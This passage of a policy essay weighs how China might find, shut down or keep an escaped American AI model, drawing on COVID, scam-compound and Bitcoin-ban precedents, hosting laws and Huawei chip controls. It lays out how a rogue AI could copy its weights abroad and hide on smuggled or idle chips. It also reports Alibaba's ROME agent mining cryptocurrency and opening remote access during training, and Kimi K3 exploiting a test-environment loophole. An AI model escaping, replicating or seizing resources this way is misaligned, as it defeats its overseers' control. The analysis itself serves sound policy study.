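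The national government might also want to keep the AI. McGuire estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States in AI, and American companies don't let Chinese institutions use their most dangerous models. MacCarthy and Schonander say that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. If a model like that escaped to a server in China, Chinese researchers could copy its weights, run them on an isolated machine, and use its answers to train their own models.

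China has made use of an American machine that ended up on its territory before. In April 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan after colliding with a fighter jet. China held the crew for 11 days and returned the plane in pieces three months later, after Chinese experts had examined it. The United States knew that China had the plane. But if Chinese officials copied an AI's weights and then stopped the AI, other governments would be unable to tell this from an honest shutdown.

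### COVID-19

The early response to COVID-19 is a useful test because it is now well known when Chinese authorities took, or declined to take, each of the four steps.

Chinese authorities began investigating quickly. On December 31, 2019, Wuhan's health commission announced 27 cases of an unexplained pneumonia, and experts from Beijing arrived in the city the same day. The World Health Organization's office in China found the announcement on the commission's website. But on January 3, Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat, and accused him of spreading false statements.

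The government took longer to act decisively. On January 14, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a private teleconference that the situation was severe, the Associated Press later reported from internal documents. The public didn't hear until January 20 that the virus was spreading between people. The government locked down Wuhan on January 23, 23 days after the first announcement.

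China shared some information with other countries but withheld some. A team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai had sequenced the virus by January 5. Zhang let a colleague publish the genome on January 11 without official permission, and the authorities closed the team's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Wuhan's mayor said later that month that a local government could release information only with authorization, so some of the silence came from national rules rather than from local officials protecting themselves.

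Foreign experts never got the access they wanted. The World Health Organization sent a team to Wuhan in January 2021, but the team couldn't get the raw data on early patients. In July 2021, China rejected a second phase of the study that would have included laboratory audits.

This is close to what the skeptics predict for rogue AI, but the comparison is weak in several ways. The outbreak began in China, so the authorities had failures of their own to hide, whereas an escaped American model would mostly embarrass Americans. To stop an AI, they might only have to disconnect some servers, not close a city of 11 million people as they did to stop the virus. They could also control what foreigners knew about Wuhan for a while, but if a rogue AI were attacking American banks, the banks would know before Beijing did.

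Speed makes the comparison more worrying. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so over a link that carries one gigabit per second, sending a copy takes:

1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second ≈ 12,500 seconds, or about 3.5 hours

In 23 days, an AI that size could send about 160 copies of itself over a single link. Each copy would still need somewhere to run, but with a delay like the one in Wuhan, China might not shut down the original until most of the copies had gone elsewhere.

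### Scammers and hackers

China's treatment of online crime is a better test of whether it would tolerate an AI that harmed only foreigners. Its 2023 campaign against gangs that targeted Chinese victims centered on Kokang, a part of Myanmar on the Chinese border. Thousands of workers there, many of them captives, ran scams from guarded compounds. In November 2023, Chinese police issued arrest warrants for leading members of the Ming family, which ran some of the compounds. China says it had received 41,000 suspects by the end of that year. In September 2025, a Chinese court sentenced 11 members of the Ming group to death.

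Compounds that were farther from China's border and aimed more at foreigners lasted longer. The US Treasury estimates that Americans lost at least $10 billion in 2024 to scams based in Southeast Asia. In 2025 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded that China's selective crackdown had encouraged gangs to target Americans instead of Chinese. One of Beijing's biggest pushes against compounds on the Thai border came after traffickers kidnapped a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, in January 2025.

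China has also preferred to deal with suspects itself. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian conglomerate, with running scam compounds that had victims around the world. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China rather than to the United States.

The Chinese state may have protected some hackers rather than just tolerating them. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese men with breaking into the networks of more than 100 companies and other organizations. According to the indictment, one of them believed that his ties to China's Ministry of State Security protected him, and he agreed with an associate not to hack Chinese targets. None of the five has stood trial, so no court has tested these allegations.

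But Beijing has sometimes acted on an American request. Shortly before Xi visited Washington in September 2015, under threat of American sanctions over hacking, China arrested several hackers whom American officials had identified, the Washington Post reported. The United States could not check how far China had gone and had to wait to find out whether it would prosecute them.

The scam compounds were in other countries, where Beijing had to work through militias and foreign governments. It could act much faster against a rogue AI in a Chinese data center. The hackers are a closer comparison because they lived in China, but they could agree to leave Chinese targets alone and expect punishment if they didn't. Beijing couldn't count on a rogue AI to keep such a deal. The record is decent evidence that China gives low priority to harm abroad, but weaker evidence that it would knowingly leave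 a rogue AI running.

### Reasons to expect more openness

Chinese expert opinion has moved since Geneva. In February 2026, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, according to aisafetychina. Chinese companies are also running into the problem themselves. Thorbecke cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, that calls the behavior of AI agents "untrustworthy". An American firm found that Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its closed environment during a security test. By December, Thorbecke thought China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

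Huawei's Eric Xu, by contrast, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that Americans were debating, and suggested that developers might need to speed up before they felt those risks.

Even the Chinese experts who favor cooperation mostly want to exchange information, which is the third step. If Beijing applied Cai Cuihong's demand for equal terms to inspections, American experts could visit a data center in Inner Mongolia only if Chinese experts could visit one in Virginia. Washington would almost certainly refuse those terms.

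Capturing an AI would also be dangerous. Weights on a disconnected disk do nothing, but researchers would have to run the model to learn what it could do, and they would have to contain a system that had already escaped from its developers. OpenAI failed to contain its own models in July, and it knew far more about them than a Chinese laboratory would know about a captured one. The model might behave well until somebody trusted it enough to connect it to a real network. This is a good reason for the Party to destroy an escaped AI, though an intelligence agency that wanted better hacking tools might accept the risk.

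Americans hide incidents too. The chatbot's error about the Chinese ship happened in the spring, and the public learned of it from CNN in September. Uber concealed a 2016 theft of data on 57 million people for about a year, and a jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. An AI company whose model had escaped might lose customers and investors by admitting it. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion only after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion publicly. These cases don't make China more likely to be open, but they do mean that a failure to share information could start on the American side.

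### An American model in a Chinese data center

Suppose a model escapes from an American company, and US agencies trace a series of bank thefts to a commercial data center in a Chinese province. Ten copies of the model are running there on 160 rented Ascend chips. Bessent calls He Lifeng and asks China to shut them down.

He Lifeng handles trade, so he has to pass the request to the security agencies. If they have only the address, they will probably ask the data center for its customer records and find a company that pays its bills. From outside the machines, a rogue AI looks like any other customer running a large model. The investigators might conclude within a day that the Americans were wrong.

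Washington could make its warning easier to check by sending a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, a short string of characters computed from the file that reveals almost nothing about its contents. If investigators found a file with the same hash, they would know the warning was true without trusting the Americans. But if the AI had converted its weights to another format to run on Ascends, the hash would no longer match. Washington could instead send test questions with the model's characteristic answers, or explain which company had lost the model and what the model could do. Beijing would also learn more about the model's value from every detail that made the warning more convincing.

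Once the investigators believed the warning, they could cut off the machines immediately or watch them for a few days to learn where else the AI was running. Police often have good reason to watch suspects before acting, and announcing the operation would alert the AI. But while the thefts continued, Washington would be unable to tell a careful investigation from stalling.

China would probably disconnect the machines within days, since it could store a copy of the weights and would gain nothing more by leaving the machines on. It might then tell Washington that it had dealt with the problem, or that it had found nothing. It might share some records of the AI's connections if it thought other copies could return from American servers. It would be much less likely to let American experts examine the machines, and more likely to ask how an American company had lost control of its model.

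If the thefts stopped, Washington would have some evidence that the AI had been shut down, although it might have moved. Washington still wouldn't know whether a Chinese laboratory now had the weights. Shutting down the AI but keeping its weights would be a good outcome for banks and other victims, because the AI would no longer be operating freely, but it could be a disaster for officials trying to preserve America's lead in AI. If those officials expected this, they might decide not to call Beijing, and instead try to hack into the data center and disable the AI themselves. Chinese officials who discovered the intrusion would then have good reason to think the United States was attacking them.

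## What China could find at home and switch off abroad

If the United States gave Beijing the address of a data center where a rogue AI was running, Chinese police could be in the building within hours. Without an address, they would have to search a country with millions of AI chips, most of them doing ordinary work. If the chips were Ascends that Huawei had sold abroad, Chinese police couldn't enter the building, and Beijing would need some remaining control over the hardware or the company running it.

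### Who is renting the machines

It is hard to rent a server anonymously in China. The *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022, English text in China Daily) forbids companies to sell cloud services or host servers for anyone who won't give a real identity. The companies must also watch for customers who use their servers for fraud, recheck suspicious accounts and pass any leads to the authorities. Business customers have to show a state-registered license, according to Microsoft's guidance for cloud customers in China.

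The Cybersecurity Law gives the authorities power over the companies that run the servers. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research center at Georgetown University, includes these provisions:

- Network operators must keep logs for at least six months.
- They must help police and state security agencies with investigations.
- Provincial officials who find a serious security risk can summon the head of the company and demand changes.
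- The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve temporary limits on communications in a region.

Even before this law existed, the authorities cut Xinjiang off from most of the internet for about ten months after riots there in July 2009.

The state also controls what a data center needs to operate. A company that hosts other people's servers needs a telecom license. Its electricity normally comes from a state-owned grid company, and its traffic runs over state-owned carriers. Once officials know where a data center is, they can disconnect it without the operator's help.

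A company that fails to keep logs faces a small fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $7,400), or more if it refuses to fix the problem or causes harm. If a company serves customers without identifying them, the authorities can even revoke its operating license in serious cases.

But none of these records show which model a customer is running. A rogue AI could use a front company or break into a verified customer's account. Identity checks are most useful once officials suspect a particular machine, because they can then find someone to question.

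China may soon tighten these rules. In January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published a draft cybercrime law that would ban tools for evading official supervision, including programs that switch a user's network address. In *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, Nie (2026) writes that companies could be fined up to 5 million yuan for failing to monitor their networks, and expects the law to pass by late 2027. Companies would also have to recheck identities when an account behaved abnormally (Human Rights Watch, 2026). A new registration requirement would cover cloud providers, among other businesses, according to Digital Policy Alert.

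Human Rights Watch considers the draft a threat to basic freedoms, and the powers that would help police find dissidents would also help them find a rogue AI. But the draft might make it harder for independent researchers to find one. According to Nie, outside researchers would need approval to probe important systems for weaknesses, and would still have to notify the police five working days in advance. A rogue AI could send out dozens of copies of itself in that time.

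### Machines that the records miss

Many of the chips in China arrived with false paperwork. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into the country in 2024 and 2025. WireScreen found dozens of Chinese vendors openly listing restricted Nvidia products on AliExpress, an online marketplace that Alibaba owns, and reports that Tsinghua University has obtained restricted chips.

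The owners of smuggled chips are hiding them mainly from the American government, but false customs papers mislead Chinese officials too. Beijing has also told technology companies to use Chinese chips at home, so a company with smuggled chips has some reason not to tell anyone about them.

A smuggled chip in a commercial data center isn't necessarily hard to find, since the operator still has to identify the customer using it. A chip in a private cluster is harder to find. A trading firm or university that runs chips for its own use has no cloud customers to identify and doesn't need a hosting license. It still has to keep network logs, but if an AI took over some of its machines, its own staff might be the only people who could notice.

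Local governments have created another hiding place by building more data centers than they could fill. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing two Chinese outlets, that as much as 80 percent of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. A rogue AI on idle chips wouldn't slow anyone else's work, and an operator desperate for revenue might ask a new customer few questions. Demand has since grown so much that fewer chips are probably idle now, though some of these data centers have outdated hardware or are too far from customers.

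Electricity records would help in some of these cases. If an almost empty data center started drawing several megawatts, the grid company would see the jump on its meter. But the power used by the 16 chips needed for one copy of Kimi K3 could easily go unnoticed in a factory or office building.

### The 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining

China has tried to find and shut down many computers before. In June 2021 the government ordered an end to Bitcoin mining, in which specialized machines compete to solve a numerical puzzle and the winners receive new coins. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the world's mining power from location data reported by mining pools, which are groups of cooperating miners.

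| Date | China's share of world mining power |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | Almost zero |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

China's share of bitcoin mining had already been falling for a year before the crackdown, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded*, so the ban doesn't explain the whole decline.

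The figure of almost zero is also misleading. In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance considers it unlikely that miners could have built so much hidden capacity in a single month. It thinks many never stopped mining, but used foreign proxy services to make their machines appear to be in other countries. As they grew more confident, they switched to Chinese proxies and reappeared in the data. Underground miners also used off-grid electricity and spread their machines over many small sites.

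Still, the ban did shut down a lot of machines. The Bitcoin network's total computing power, which can be estimated without relying on where miners say they are, had fallen by June 27 to less than a third of its earlier level. Mining in China also recovered, if the location data are roughly right. China's share hardly changed between September 2021 and January 2022, but the world total was growing, so China's mining power rose by about 30 percent in those four months despite the official ban.

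Four years after China banned Bitcoin mining, it still had about 14 percent of the world's mining power, or 145 million trillion calculations a second, according to an estimate by the mining company Luxor cited in Bitcoin News. If the machines used 20 joules per trillion calculations, which is typical of recent models, they drew about 2.9 gigawatts, roughly as much as Russia's illegal miners used before the crackdown there.

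In some ways, AI clusters would be easier to find than mining machines. A miner can run one cheap machine in a shed with a slow internet connection, while a large AI model needs several expensive chips with fast links between them. The Chinese government could also ask Huawei who bought its Ascend chips, and officials already supervise who gets the scarcest chips.

But after the ban on Bitcoin mining, a running mining machine was evidence of an offense. The government wants companies to build AI clusters, so inspectors would have to work out what each one was doing. They also couldn't measure their progress by watching a public network, as they could with Bitcoin, so they might not know whether they had found half of the rogue AI's copies or nearly all of them.

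Local officials can also falsify the records that inspectors rely on. In August 2023 a Chinese court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Party secretary of Fuzhou, Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. Before the national ban, Xiao had supported a huge mining company there and, according to state media, had told officials to falsify reports of its electricity use.

Beijing would probably search harder for a rogue AI than it did for cryptocurrency miners, who were mostly wasting electricity and moving money in ways it disliked. The mining ban suggests that Beijing could close large sites within weeks. There is much less reason to expect that it could close the small ones, and a rogue AI can survive on very few chips.

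### How Alibaba caught its own agent

Alibaba's paper *Let It Flow* (2025) describes in unusual detail how an AI agent misused the servers it was being trained on. The agent, ROME, was learning to do software work by practicing tasks and receiving rewards for success. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers. Some of the traffic was probing Alibaba's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

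The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside break-in. But the alerts kept coming back at irregular times, in several training runs. When they compared the alert times with records of the agent's actions, they found that ROME had been running the commands itself. It had diverted GPUs from its training to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection that could give an outside computer remote access to an Alibaba machine. None of this was in its instructions or necessary for its tasks.

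The team then searched the logs for similar behavior and categorized what it found. It built training tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of an agent completing them safely. The model is now open source. In its account of the incident, the team doesn't say how much computing power ROME diverted or whether Alibaba told the authorities.

ROME wasn't a rogue AI, since Alibaba still controlled the servers and could stop the training. The conditions for catching it were also unusually good, because one company owned the model, the servers and the firewall, and the researchers had complete records of what the agent had done. If ROME had belonged to an outside customer, Alibaba Cloud would have seen the same alerts but might not have been able to find their cause.

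Mining traffic is also a familiar warning sign. An agent that earned money by writing software or blog posts would send ordinary encrypted web traffic, as thousands of other customers do. Still, the firewall flagged ROME before the people training it noticed. Large cloud companies with good network monitoring are probably China's best chance of noticing a rogue AI early, and a small local data center may have no comparable monitoring.

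### What Huawei could withdraw after a sale

Huawei would keep some influence over Ascend chips it sold abroad, because buyers would still need help running them. The delays in the table are rough estimates for a cluster that is already working.

| What Huawei could withdraw | What would happen | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Remote management, if Huawei runs the site | Huawei could turn off the machines before leaving | Minutes |
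| Engineers | New installations and large training runs would stall | Days to weeks |
| Software updates | New models would be harder to run, and security flaws would remain | Months |
| Spare parts | The cluster would shrink as parts failed | Months to years |

Only the first would quickly stop a rogue AI. According to OpenStack, an open-source cloud project, Huawei's servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets an administrator turn the machine on or off over a network. openUBMC's *Product Classification Description and Precautions* lists recent Ascend systems, including the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, among servers with remote management.

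This tool is for whoever administers the machine, normally the buyer. Huawei could use it only with a password and a network connection to the controller. A government that expected interference could change the password or disconnect the controller from outside networks. Huawei's *Atlas Center Training Server 23.0.3 (and Later) npu-smi Command Reference 06*, a manual for configuring Ascend servers, is written for customers' administrators as well as Huawei's engineers, so customers don't depend on Huawei for routine control.

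Updates also give Huawei little immediate power over chips abroad. Huawei Cloud's *Upgrading the Ascend NPU Firmware* describes the process for an older Ascend server, in which the customer's administrator uploads a file and installs it by hand. If Huawei stopped providing these files, the chips would keep running the software they already had.

Huawei could try to hide a restriction in an update. Huawei Cloud's *Before You Start* warns that some Ascend servers can't return to an earlier driver or firmware version, so a buyer who installed a harmful update might have trouble removing it. But a government that had quarreled with Beijing over a rogue AI would be foolish to install anything new from Huawei. The trick would also make other foreign customers afraid to update their chips.

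Nvidia's departure from Russia shows how slowly the loss of a chipmaker's support takes effect. Nvidia stopped selling there in 2022 and closed its Russian operation that October, but more than two years later its chips were still the most popular in Russian data centers. Russian buyers could get replacements through traders, and a buyer of Ascend chips could probably do the same in Shenzhen.

Losing Huawei's engineers would hurt a haven's efforts to train a large model much more than it would affect copies of a model that already ran well. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascend chips even with those engineers helping, so a government attempting one might have to give up if they left.

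### Location checks and remote shutdown

There is no public evidence that Ascend chips can verify their own location or that Huawei can shut them down remotely. Either feature could still exist, since Huawei would have good reason to keep it secret. But other governments can't plan on asking Huawei to shut the chips down when it may not be able to.

A location check can rely on the time that a signal takes to travel. A server in a known place sends a request to the chip, which answers with a signature from a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the farthest the chip could be is:

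200,000 kilometers per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers

A slow answer is harder to interpret, because the chip might be far away or the network busy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the US Commerce Department could periodically ask buyers to have their chips contact the nearest of these servers. The Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

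In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that could report a chip's location. The software only sends information out, and Nvidia said it had no way to disable a GPU remotely (Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia privately told him it could implement the tracking the bill calls for (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's industry association had called such requirements "potentially infeasible".

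If Huawei adopted a similar location check, it could find out that chips it had sold to Malaysia were now in Iran, or at least that they had stopped responding. That would help against smuggling, but it would do little about a government that bought Ascends openly and later sheltered a rogue AI, because everyone would already know where the chips were. The check also wouldn't reveal what a chip was running.

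A feature built into new chips would also come too late for existing ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that such a feature would take more than a year to spread through most of the world's stock. Adding it to older chips would require finding them first. If estimates of its output are right, Huawei will have shipped almost 3 million Ascend chips from 2024 through 2026, and a haven could choose to buy only those.

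### China's objection to Nvidia's H20

China has already argued publicly against building these features into chips. On July 31, 2025, shortly after Washington let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" (Fortune, 2025). The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips.

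The regulator's statement didn't include any test showing that the H20 had such features. Nvidia denied that it did, and argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips shouldn't have them. Within weeks, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Beijing may have partly wanted a reason to steer buyers toward Chinese chips, but the security worry was plausible given what American lawmakers were proposing.

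State television later defined backdoors to include a manufacturer controlling a device directly by remote command, the Hong Kong news service 經濟通 reported. A security expert compared a backdoor in a chip to a seller hiding an electronic key in a smart lock.

If Washington asked Beijing to have Huawei build a remote shutdown into Ascends, it would be requesting a feature that Chinese state television has condemned as a backdoor. Foreign buyers would object for the same reasons China did, especially governments like Malaysia's and Egypt's that want their own chips for sensitive work. Huawei has also spent years denying that its network equipment contains backdoors, and a shutdown switch in its AI chips would revive those suspicions. A rogue AI with good hacking skills might also learn to use the switch to shut down other people's data centers.

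A location check would be easier to defend if Huawei disclosed it and buyers agreed to it in the contract. State television's example of a built-in backdoor was a camera that the manufacturer turned on without the user noticing, and a disclosed check wouldn't fit that description. Beijing might even want one, since it would show whether traders were sending scarce Ascend chips abroad.

### Chinese companies' data centers abroad

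China has a better chance of switching off chips abroad when a Chinese company runs the data center. Under international law, a state can claim jurisdiction over its citizens and companies even when they act in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines which governments might have such a claim over 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States.

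Richardson and colleagues found that Chinese companies operated about 60 of the projects, or 8 percent, and accounted for 5 percent of the total investment. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects and accounted for 48 percent of the investment. The Chinese figures include some projects inside China, and the researchers think these figures are too low because public information is scarce. More than half of all the projects had no identifiable operator.

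The Chinese companies' foreign projects were concentrated in African and South Asian countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. One of these countries could become a haven for a rogue AI unwittingly, though they aren't the states most likely to shelter one deliberately. If a local government wanted the AI gone and a Chinese company ran the building, Beijing and the local government could work together to remove it using the company's passwords.

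China's Cybersecurity Law gives Beijing little power over Chinese companies' servers abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the law still covers only networks inside China, so its rules on keeping logs and helping the police don't automatically apply to a Chinese company's servers in Ghana. The Library of Congress's *China* (2026) reports that recent amendments expanded the law's effect abroad, but the expansion mainly concerns foreigners who endanger China's own networks. Other laws reach further, such as the National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese organizations to support the state's intelligence work.

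Beijing might not need a precise legal basis. Huawei's and Alibaba's executives live in China, and both companies depend on the government's goodwill. If officials told either company to turn off a foreign data center, it would probably do so, even if it expected the customer to sue.

Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control, because the host government can make its own demands of the company. In September 2025 the Dutch government took power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. A government protecting a rogue AI could go further by sending soldiers to the data center, ordering local staff to keep the machines running, and cutting the company's remote access.

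Beijing would therefore have to act before the host government expected it. A Chinese company with remote access could turn off a data center in Russia in minutes if nobody there had been warned. If Beijing spent a week asking Moscow for permission, Russian officials would have time to take over the controls. But turning off the machines without asking would anger an important partner, and would also cut off every other customer in the building unless the company knew which chips the AI was using.
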